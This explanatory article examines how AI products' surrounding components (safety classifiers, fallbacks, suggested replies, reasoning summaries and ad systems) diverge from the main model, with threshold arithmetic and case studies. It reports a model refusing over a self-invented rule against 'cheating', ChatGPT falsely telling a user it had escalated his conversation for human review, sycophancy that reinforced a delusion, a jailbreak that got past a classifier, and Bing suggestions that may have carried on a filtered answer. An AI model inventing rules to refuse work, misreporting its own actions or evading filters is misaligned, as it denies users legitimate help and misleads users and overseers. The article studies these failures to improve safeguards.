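OpenAI notes that this fall was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of recordings. If the two models' results were independent, a gap of this size would reach the usual 5% threshold only with about 270 recordings for each model, so a smaller test could easily have missed a real decline. On the generated prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91, but OpenAI warns that strong results there may not carry over to real use, because users' conversations are longer and more ambiguous.

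Emotional reliance is also the problem that delegation is likely to help least. A lonely person who wants to chat doesn't need a web search, so GPT-Live probably does most of the talking itself, and OpenAI built it to be pleasant to talk to. OpenAI has promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term after launch. The published scores compare the new voice model with the old one, not with the text models behind it, so they don't show whether ChatGPT meets the same standard in speech as in text.

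A newer model, GPT-Live-1.1, has powered voice for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October 2026, and OpenAI opened it to developers in November, as 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) reported. It recognises letters and numbers more reliably, which should help with drug names and doses, and developers can again choose the model it delegates work to. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the July scores apply only to its predecessor.

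## Safety classifiers and their disagreements with the main model

A safety classifier can override the router's or the user's choice of model by blocking a message or sending it to a different model. Because the classifier is trained separately, it sometimes disagrees with the main model. It may block a question that the main model would have answered well, or it may flag a problem in the main model's answers without triggering any action.

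### From a score to a decision

A classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the product blocks any message that scores above a threshold the developer sets. Suppose 10,000 messages about health and biology reach an input check, and 20 of them come from people who mean harm. This confusion table, which uses invented numbers, shows how many decisions are right and wrong at two thresholds.

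| | Blocked at 0.1 | Allowed at 0.1 | Blocked at 0.5 | Allowed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful messages | 19 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 9,980 harmless messages | 800 | 9,180 | 108 | 9,872 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the check misses 5% of harmful messages and blocks 8% of harmless ones. At 0.5, it misses 25% and blocks about 1%. Harmful messages are so rare that most blocked messages are harmless at either threshold. Users who complain that a safety check mostly stops innocent people are therefore often right, but that doesn't prove the threshold is wrong.

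Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches four more harmful messages and blocks 692 more harmless ones, or 173 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, R the cost of blocking a harmless message and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking then costs (1 − p)R on average and allowing costs pM, so the developer should block when

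p > R / (R + M)

If missing a harmful message is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is 0.01. The classifier therefore blocks a message with a 3% chance of being harmful, and the warfarin question could easily get a score like that because of the phrase "How much is too much?"

A more capable main model raises M, because it could give more help to someone planning harm, so the threshold should be lower. A fallback lowers R, because the user still gets an answer from another model. If it halves R in this example, the threshold drops to about 0.005. The developer then has a reason to accept more false alarms, although each one is less annoying.

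Real scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so developers have to find workable thresholds by testing. The formula still helps explain the choices Anthropic made in 2026.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI.

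Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so it is unusually easy to tell which component causes the over-refusals. Anthropic found that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests in the areas its usage policy covers. On benchmarks, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't fire, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do. So when Fable 5 refuses a harmless biology question, the classifier is probably responsible.

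Users noticed immediately, and The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) appeared the day after the launch.

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's tests showed that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months.

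Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach for cybersecurity. The classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the classifier will usually unlock only requests in the margin.

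Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of June.

Anthropic said the bypass had reached only the margin, since every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If governments treat any bypass as a failure, even one that unlocks nothing dangerous, developers will have to guard the margin as strictly as they guard against the harm itself. They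 may then want a second margin around the first, and users will get more false alarms.

### Rewriting the classifier's constitution

Anthropic's biology classifier has its own constitution, a set of rules for distinguishing content to block from content to allow. A small classifier may well need such rules more than Claude does. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution in full, but its August announcement only describes the classifier's rules, so readers can't compare the two line by line.

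The announcement, dated 7 August 2026, describes how Anthropic changed the classifier:

1. Staff rewrote the rules over several weeks and described benign uses in detail, so that the classifier would let them through.
2. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. They developed new training data based on the revised rules.
4. They retrained the classifier on that data.
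5. They checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content while allowing more benign requests. (Dual-use work can serve good or bad ends.)

The third and fourth steps are necessary because this classifier learns its rules from examples, unlike classifiers that read a written policy each time they run.

In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still fall back, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The warfarin question is hard to classify under these rules because it is an everyday health question about a toxic dose.

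The 85% figure alone doesn't show that the classifier improved. In the confusion table, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 also cuts blocked messages by 85%, from 819 to 123, but it increases missed harmful messages from one to five. A better classifier could achieve the same cut without missing more harmful messages.

Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, and the check in the last step supports that. But "generally" is vague, and the announcement gives no miss rates. Miss rates on the same test set before and after the update would settle the question without revealing the threshold to attackers.

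### What happens after a fallback

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happens when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. Claude usually reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation, using Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label on the response showing which model wrote it. ChatGPT's users had no such label when OpenAI began its safety routing in 2025.

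OpenAI's routing worked message by message, whereas one flagged question can move Claude to Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Even then, the original question is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

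The user may not have typed the text that caused the switch, because the classifiers check everything the main model reads, including stored memories, web search results, files and content from connected apps. This is sensible security because an attacker could put a dangerous request in a file and type only "follow the instructions". The tests by Nawal and colleagues also support checking requests and web pages together.

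A safety classifier can baffle an innocent user when retrieved text or the product's memory triggers it. Suppose someone asks Fable 5 why flu vaccines change every year, and the retriever returns a technical paper on altering the virus. The question is harmless and the paper is relevant, but the classifier could still fire. Rewording the question might change what the retriever returns, but it wouldn't remove a trigger in memory.

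A false alarm can also cost the customer money. When a request is blocked before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges for it only if its biology, distillation or frontier-development classifier made the block. (Distillation means using a model's outputs to train a copy.) Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives were rarest in these categories as of September 2026. The Opus response costs extra, though Anthropic gives a credit towards the cost of reprocessing the conversation.

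The classifier for frontier AI development caused a different argument because at first it worked without telling users. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that after criticism the company decided to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, while warning that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had updated its system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Telling users about a block matters more here than the exact threshold, because a user who knows can rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere, while someone who unknowingly gets a weaker answer may rely on it.

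Classifiers can also stop Claude partway through an answer. The chatbot app from the Chinese company DeepSeek did this more crudely, removing answers after its model had written them. Users could see that a filter in the app applied a stricter standard than the model did. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the app, in which case any remaining refusals must come from the model's training or the new set-up.

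### One biology question, three Claude models

How Claude handles a biology question depends on which model the user has selected. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for the Opus models, including Opus 5.5.

| Model selected | Question about symptoms | Dual-use virology question |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers, unless its own safeguards block the question |
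| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 answers | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Fable usually answers | Usually falls back to Opus 5 |

In all three cases, Opus 5 will probably write the answer to the virology question. A user who selected Opus 5 gets the answer without interruption, while one who selected the newer Opus 5.5 sees a notice, may be charged extra, and continues the conversation on Opus 5.

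Anthropic cites capability as the reason for the difference. It judged Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk, so it gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable and has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. In the formula above, M is smaller for Opus 5, so the threshold can be higher.

Anthropic already defends this difference in public. Its concern about help with dangerous biology is the same for both models, but they behave differently because they can give different amounts of help. Fable 5's fallback sends the riskiest questions to Opus 5, which has weaker checks, so the arrangement depends on Anthropic not having underestimated how much dangerous help Opus 5 can give.

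### Allan Brooks and the unused warning

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that they exchanged more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

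Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) wrote that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. According to Futurism, these were classifiers that OpenAI had developed earlier that year and released publicly as part of research with MIT. They measure qualities, such as sycophancy, that can reinforce delusions. When Adler ran them on the transcript, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's "uniqueness".

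These rates come from one man's conversation, which Adler chose because it had gone badly wrong, so they are hard to interpret without the rates for ordinary conversations. A rate of 85% for unwavering agreement would be a weak warning if the same classifiers found it in 70% of everyday chats, and a very strong one if they found it in 5%. The classifiers could also misjudge a flattering phrase and repeat that mistake across thousands of similar messages.

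Adler also ran the classifiers after the event, so his analysis shows that OpenAI had built tools that could have detected the problem, but it doesn't show that the tools raised an alarm at the time. Futurism noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used them in ChatGPT. Adler went further, telling Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved responses to people in distress and strengthened safeguards on sensitive topics.

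The main model made the missing connection worse by making false claims about the safety system to a user who badly needed one. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation inside OpenAI. It later told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the conversation was awaiting human review. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review, and Adler adds that it can't see whether automatic systems have flagged anything either.

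Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which told him how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. Adler recommends giving ChatGPT an accurate, up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. He also suggests that companies use the safety tools they already have and nudge people to start fresh chats, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long ones.

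A classifier can also monitor the wrong participant. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse "user content and behavior" for signs of policy violations or harmful activity. Those systems are suited to finding a user who is planning an attack. Brooks wasn't planning an attack, and the messages that needed flagging were ChatGPT's.

Someone or something also has to act on the flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. If people have to read every flagged message, the number of staff effectively determines the threshold for flagging. An automatic response could avoid that limit. For example, a product could count flags over a whole conversation and, once most of the recent replies had been flagged for excessive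 agreement, tell the main model to stop agreeing and to suggest a break.

### Hate speech, judged twice by the same company

Some companies sell a moderation endpoint, a classifier that outside developers can call to check text, alongside their chat models. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems judged hate speech: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four chat models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

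The study used more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. A typical hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, added an insult and sometimes ended with a call to harm or exclude the group. Because only the group changed between versions, a system's scores for the same insult could be compared across groups. The study also included positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms.

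OpenAI's endpoint and GPT-4o gave fairly close average scores to hateful sentences about "woke people" (0.417 and 0.464), but not to those about Christians (0.814 and 0.588). A developer who compared them only on the first group might have concluded that they shared a standard. Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.943 on all the hateful sentences, compared with 0.797 for Mistral Large. Mistral's endpoint also gave most of the sentences nearly the same score, while the scores from OpenAI's endpoint covered much of the scale.

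Neither OpenAI nor Mistral had documented the score at which its moderation endpoint flags text as hate speech, so Fasching and Lelkes inferred the thresholds from the results. OpenAI's seemed to be about 0.40 and Mistral's 0.629, so a sentence that scored 0.5 on both would count as hate speech for OpenAI but not for Mistral. The chat models had no single threshold. GPT-4o's was close to zero for some slurs, so it labelled nearly every sentence containing them as hateful. A fixed threshold isn't necessarily fairer, because, as Fasching and Lelkes point out, the bias may be in the scores instead.

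Positive sentences produced some of the widest gaps. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o averaged 0.000. For sentences that combined praise with a racial slur against Black people, Claude's averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. A developer who used OpenAI's endpoint to screen messages for a product built on Claude would let through sentences that Claude scored as plainly hateful.

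It is hard to say which system was right. The researchers' school, the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that they are now comparing the systems' judgements with people's. The researchers gave the chat models no definition of hate speech, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. The sentences were artificial and in English, and Mistral Large often refused to score slurs, which makes its averages less reliable.

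The study also provides only limited evidence about the models inside ChatGPT. OpenAI offers its endpoint to outside developers, and the paper doesn't establish that ChatGPT uses the same classifier. A chat model's score for a sentence also doesn't show how the model would respond to a user who wrote it. For example, GPT-4o might rate an insult as only moderately hateful and still refuse to repeat it.

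Later research suggests that safety training doesn't fully explain such differences. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, concluded that "censorship-as-deployed" was a better way to interpret differences between models than safety alignment alone. On that view, a company that wants its classifier and its main model to agree about hate speech has to compare them under the instructions and restrictions they have in the product.

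## Suggested replies, summaries and other text around the answer

Safety classifiers control whether an answer reaches the user. Other components add text around it, such as suggested follow-up questions, summaries of the model's reasoning and, on some ChatGPT plans since February 2026, advertisements. Users can easily assume that the model that wrote the answer also wrote all of this text, although each piece may follow a different standard.

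### Predicting the next click

A developer can train a separate model, usually a small one, to read the conversation and suggest a few likely next messages for the user, or instruct the main model to write these suggestions after its answer. The second method benefits from the main model's better training, but that training mostly covers what the model should write as the assistant, and suggestions require it to write as the user.

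Either way, an obvious goal is to predict what the user will click. People often ask for things that chatbots refuse, so a model that predicts users' messages accurately will sometimes predict a request that the main model would refuse. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the product has just answered the warfarin question and has two candidates for the next suggestion.

| Suggestion | Chance of a click | Chance the product answers | Chance of a click that gets an answer |
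|---|---|---|---|
| What dose of warfarin is dangerous? | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Should he tell his doctor about the ginkgo? | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

A generator that ranks by clicks alone picks the first question, and four out of five users who click on it get a refusal. A generator that ranks by the last column picks the second. To estimate the chance of an answer, the developer has to run each suggestion through the input check or have the main model draft a reply before anyone clicks. The input check takes little compute but doesn't detect questions that the main model itself would refuse. Drafting replies would catch those, but the model would write many answers that nobody reads.

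### Smart Reply and Smart Compose

Google ran into this problem with Smart Reply, a feature launched in 2015 that offered three short replies to an email. Greg Corrado, a research scientist at Google, wrote that year that an early prototype kept suggesting "I love you". Google had trained it to produce likely replies, and people often send that one, so it was a safe bet whenever the system was unsure.

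Google's fix was to take account of how common a reply is in general. The simplest version of this is

score(r) = P(r | message) / P(r)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a colleague asks to move a meeting to Friday. If "I love you" has a 3% chance of following this message and a 4% chance of following any message, it scores 0.75. If "Friday works for me" has a 2% chance of following this message and a 0.1% chance of following any message, it scores 20. Google also had Smart Reply choose from a list of responses prepared in advance, which let staff remove unsuitable ones. A chatbot can't easily use such a list, because its suggestions have to fit conversations about anything.

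Smart Compose, which followed in 2018, finishes people's sentences as they type. That November, Reuters reported that a Google researcher had typed a line about meeting an investor and Smart Compose had suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Google tried several remedies, found none reliable, and stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. This also blocked correct suggestions, such as "her" in an email about somebody's sister, but Google said it affected fewer than 1% of the cases where Smart Compose would have made a suggestion. In both products, Google could see the fault in the suggestion itself, whereas a chatbot's suggestion can look fine and reveal a problem only after the user clicks on it.

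### The question that ended a Bing chat

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers in February 2023. On 17 February, after reports of bizarre and hostile conversations, it capped sessions at five turns. Willison also described "aggressive filters" that cut off conversations.

Five days later Davey Alba, a reporter, thanked the chatbot for being cheerful. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’*, Bing replied politely and offered several follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When Alba clicked that question, Bing answered that it would "prefer not to continue this conversation". She asked whether she had said something wrong and got several blank responses. A Microsoft spokesperson didn't explain the contradiction, but said the company would keep tuning its "techniques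 and limits" during the preview.

The chatbot's hidden instructions, which had leaked earlier that month, help explain what happened. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces them. They refer to the chatbot by its internal name, Sydney, and require it to follow every response with short suggestions for the user's next turn. The suggestions should be relevant and inoffensive. They shouldn't be generic, such as "thank you", or propose tasks that Sydney can't perform, such as booking a flight.

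So Microsoft had foreseen that Bing might suggest something it couldn't do. The leaked list has no equivalent rule against suggesting topics that Bing wouldn't discuss. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft restricted talk of feelings in a hurry without updating the rules for suggestions, although the company never confirmed this.

If the leaked instructions were still in force, the main model wrote the question about feelings. Either the model or a separate filter may have written the refusal. The blank responses that followed seem more like a filter, but either is possible. If the model wrote both the question and the refusal, using one model for everything didn't make the product consistent, because the model followed one instruction when it wrote the suggestion and another when it responded to the click.

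### Suggestions that carried on a removed answer

The other Bing case is less well documented. A Reddit user posted a screenshot of a conversation about a seriously ill child, in which Microsoft's filter had apparently removed Bing's answer. The three suggested replies underneath, which were meant to be things for the user to say, read as a continuation of Bing's message. One was "Please don't give up on your child."

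The forum post *Bing finding ways to bypass Microsoft’s filters without being asked* drew wider attention to the screenshot. Its author already knew that a neural network wrote the suggestions, but was struck that the user hadn't asked for anything special and that the messages sounded so desperate. Other Reddit users reported similar but less dramatic experiences. The author had no access to Bing to test it, and acknowledged that the case could be a fluke or a prank.

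If the screenshot is genuine, there are several ways it could have come about, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Why the suggestions continued the answer | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A different suggestion model | Microsoft was trying out another model that sometimes wrote Bing's side of the conversation instead of the user's | The same mistake after answers that the filter left alone |
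| An interrupted answer | The filter cut the answer off, so the most likely next text was the rest of it | The mistake appears only after an interruption |
| Generalisation from training | The model had learned from stories and real events in which censored people find another channel | Other workarounds when a filter intervenes, not only in suggestions |
| Selection | The product generated many candidates and displayed the ones the filter passed | Suggestions that look harmless individually, in conversations where the filter rejects most of the text |

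A plain software fault is also possible, with pieces of the intended answer ending up in the slots for suggestions.

Selection can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose the filter misses 5% of unacceptable candidates, the misses are independent, and the product generates 20 such candidates. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

This can happen without anyone intending to evade the filter. "Please don't give up on your child" would probably pass almost any filter that checked it on its own. But selection only explains which candidates the user saw, not why the candidates were in Bing's voice, so one of the other explanations is still needed.

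The leaked instructions tell the main model to write the suggestions, which is evidence against a separate suggestion model. They don't rule one out, because Microsoft could have been testing another set-up on some users. But they fit the interrupted answer rather well. A model that had just written half a reassuring message to a parent could easily have gone on reassuring in the three short lines it had to write next. This would also explain the desperate tone, which suits a message about a sick child and needn't reflect any attitude to the filter.

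Generalisation from training is more plausible than it sounds, because it doesn't require the model to plan anything. The model would only have to predict that text in a censored conversation tends to continue in some other way. But one screenshot is poor evidence for this when there is a simpler explanation. Microsoft could have distinguished between these explanations by interrupting a few hundred harmless answers and counting how often the suggestions continued them.

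Whichever is right, the suggestions gave the user part of an answer that the product had withheld. They may have been harmless here, and even kind, but on another subject they could have included something the filter was meant to block.

### Apple's notification summaries

A summary only has to be short and faithful to the original. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about a feature that condensed several phone notifications into one. A summary of BBC News alerts had included the claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC hadn't reported it. In January another summary described the darts player Luke Littler as the winner of the world championship before he had played the final.

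The source alerts were accurate in these cases, and the summariser introduced the errors. It had little to work with, because a news alert is already a short summary of an article. A garbled chatbot memory, like the one about warfarin, is at least the product's own mistake about its own user, but Apple's summaries appeared beside the BBC's logo, so readers had reason to blame the BBC.

Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. In mid-January 2025 it went further and suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its software, and put the remaining summaries in italics. Later in 2025 it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. Apple was honest to include the warning, but someone who has to open the article to check the summary saves no time.

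### Summaries of hidden reasoning

ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning from OpenAI's reasoning models, written by a separate model, rather than the full reasoning. That summary could contain forbidden content even if the answer is a proper refusal. A model might go over part of a dangerous recipe while deciding not to provide it, and an accurate summary would include that part.

In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had trained the summariser to avoid producing disallowed content. To test this, it gave its standard refusal prompts to an earlier model, o1-preview, and looked for cases where the summary contained disallowed content but the answer didn't. This happened in 0.06% of completions. OpenAI also checked for summaries that improperly reproduced training data and found none.

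The rate is low, but so is the main model's own failure rate. On the standard refusal test, o1-preview's answers were free of unsafe content 99.5% of the time. If both figures cover the same prompts, the summariser raised the share of conversations containing unsafe text from about 0.5% to about 0.56%. Roughly one in nine of the failures a user could see therefore came from the summariser alone, and a company that tested only the answers would have missed them.

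OpenAI didn't repeat the tests for o1, on the grounds that it was using the same summariser. That is reasonable up to a point. But a summariser's output depends on what it receives, and o1's reasoning could differ from o1-preview's in length and content. (ChatGPT didn't summarise o1's reasoning about images at the time, so the tests didn't need to cover that.)

Neither test measured whether the summaries were accurate, and the same system card includes an example that shows why accuracy matters. A user asked for help with a study plan for a university in China. In its hidden reasoning, o1 concluded that writing one would be a form of academic cheating, but it told the user only that it couldn't help. OpenAI classed this as a "hallucinated policy", meaning a rule the model had made up. An automated monitor found similar cases in 0.09% of about 100,000 responses to synthetic prompts.

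The applicant would have learned from a faithful summary that the model refused because of a supposed rule against cheating, which they could have disputed. If they had read only that the model was "considering the guidelines", the invented rule would have looked official. Training a summariser to avoid forbidden content is sensible, but it can reward summaries that misrepresent the model's reasoning, so a developer needs to measure both faithfulness and avoidance of forbidden content.

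### How ChatGPT selects advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, and adults on more expensive plans don't see them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the programme was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August and had reached 89 countries by October.

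EconoTimes describes a chain of components that resembles a second, smaller assistant:

1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and vectors, and uses them to find possible adverts.
2. A language model trained for the job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks assess each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while other filters apply advertisers' targeting, budgets and OpenAI's policies.
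4. An auction sets the placement and the price.
5. A last check can suppress an advert that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the advert.

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, says the language model runs the auctions, whereas EconoTimes reports that an auction tool makes the decision. Both could be true if the model calls the tool. The distinction matters because a pricing formula is easier to audit than a language model's judgement.

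*Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price but doesn't give the exact formula. In the usual version, each advert's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins and pays 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 a click. But a highly relevant product, such as a ginkgo supplement advertised in response to a question about ginkgo, isn't necessarily good for the user.

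Advertisers can't see the queries their adverts matched, and OpenAI has no plans to give them prompt-level reports (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). OpenAI could easily defend this in public, since the queries might reveal what people had told ChatGPT. But without seeing the queries, advertisers can't check whether the query-writer understood the conversation.

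### What OpenAI promises about separation

OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), an executive named Awan told reporters the same about ChatGPT's "core organic model". OpenAI adds in its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that ChatGPT can't see them by default, and that advertisers can't shape or rank its responses.

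This division is much stricter than Bing's in 2023. Bing's leaked instructions let the main model write a search query for advertisements after it had responded, so the same model served both the user and the advertising business.

The advertising system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, may also use past chats and memories. The main model doesn't receive the advert unless the user shares it through a menu. This keeps the advert from influencing the answer, but it also means that the main model can't warn the user about the advert. If ChatGPT explains that ginkgo may be risky with warfarin and an advert for ginkgo follows, neither the main model nor the advertising system has broken its own standard.

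OpenAI's rule against placing adverts near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, should prevent this. To apply the rule, some component has to decide which conversations are about personal health, which adds another boundary to those the safety classifier and the main model already draw. The warfarin question is easy to classify. "What are the best supplements for memory?" is harder, because it could count as shopping or as health, and the user might mention the warfarin only in a later message. According to the help page, health advertisers who meet strict criteria may be eligible, so suitable adverts for such a question may well exist.

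Outsiders can check the promise by testing whether adverts change the answers. OpenAI has made this fairly easy, because people on the Free plan can switch adverts off in return for lower limits and fewer tools. A researcher could put the same few thousand shopping questions to accounts with and without adverts, with memory off, and compare how often each brand appears. OpenAI would find it hard to explain any consistent difference. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines a different question, who sees the adverts.

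That test would miss an influence that affected every account equally. If OpenAI trained the main model on signals that happened to favour commercially useful conversations, all accounts would get the same altered answers, and the two systems could still run on separate code. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and its Model Spec commits it not to optimise model responses for revenue. But outsiders can't check this part of the promise by comparing accounts, because it concerns training.

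In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advert chat with an agent sponsored by a business. Someone could ask ChatGPT which mattress to buy, get an answer written for their benefit, then click on the advert below and continue the conversation with an agent whose sponsor sells mattresses. OpenAI's promise of independence covers ChatGPT's answers, but a user who moves between the two chats in a single click may assume that it also covers the agent's.

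## Tests of the whole product

Developers and outside researchers have four main ways to find out how an assembled product behaves.

| Method | What the tester does | What it can catch | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test | Sends requests to the finished product and judges what comes out | Failures that reach the user, whatever their cause | An ordinary account |
| Ablation | Repeats a test with one component switched off | What that component adds, and what it costs | Control of the product |
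| Paired test | Puts the same question to two components | Standards that conflict | The output of both components |
| Tracing | Works back from one failure through the components' records | The component to fix | Logs of every stage |

### End-to-end tests of ChatGPT's images

OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. It tested the product's two image models, Sunburst and Flare, with all the safeguards running, using adversarial prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. For Sunburst, OpenAI reported that 77.0% of prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in an unsafe image that the user would see.

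Several components can block a prompt. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policy before the image model receives it. A separate safety model then checks the text, any pictures the user uploaded and the finished image. The results for Sunburst show that the product relies on these checks much more for some subjects than for others. The last column is b/(b + u), where b is the share of prompts blocked and u is the share that produced an unsafe image.

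| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |

For sexual content, the product's safety depends almost entirely on its blocking components. Only one prompt in ten produced a safe image, so if the blocking failed, the product might produce forbidden images for most of the rest. Most prompts about wrongdoing produced a safe image without any block, but the blocking components seem to have caught a smaller share of the rest than they did for sexual content.

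These block rates are probably too high, because some prompts that OpenAI blocked early might not have led to an unsafe image. If only a share h of the blocked prompts would have led to one, the true rate is hb/(hb + u). If h is one half, the rate for sexual content falls only from 99.4% to 98.8%, but the rate for wrongdoing falls from 78.1% to 64.1%.

The samples also seem to be small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the smallest set consistent with the wrongdoing percentages has 245 prompts, with 25 blocks and 7 unsafe images. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the block rate runs from about 61% to 89%. The product showed no unsafe images on extremism, but those percentages could come from a set of just 39 prompts. A product that failed on 5% of such prompts would still show no unsafe images in a set that size about one time in seven.

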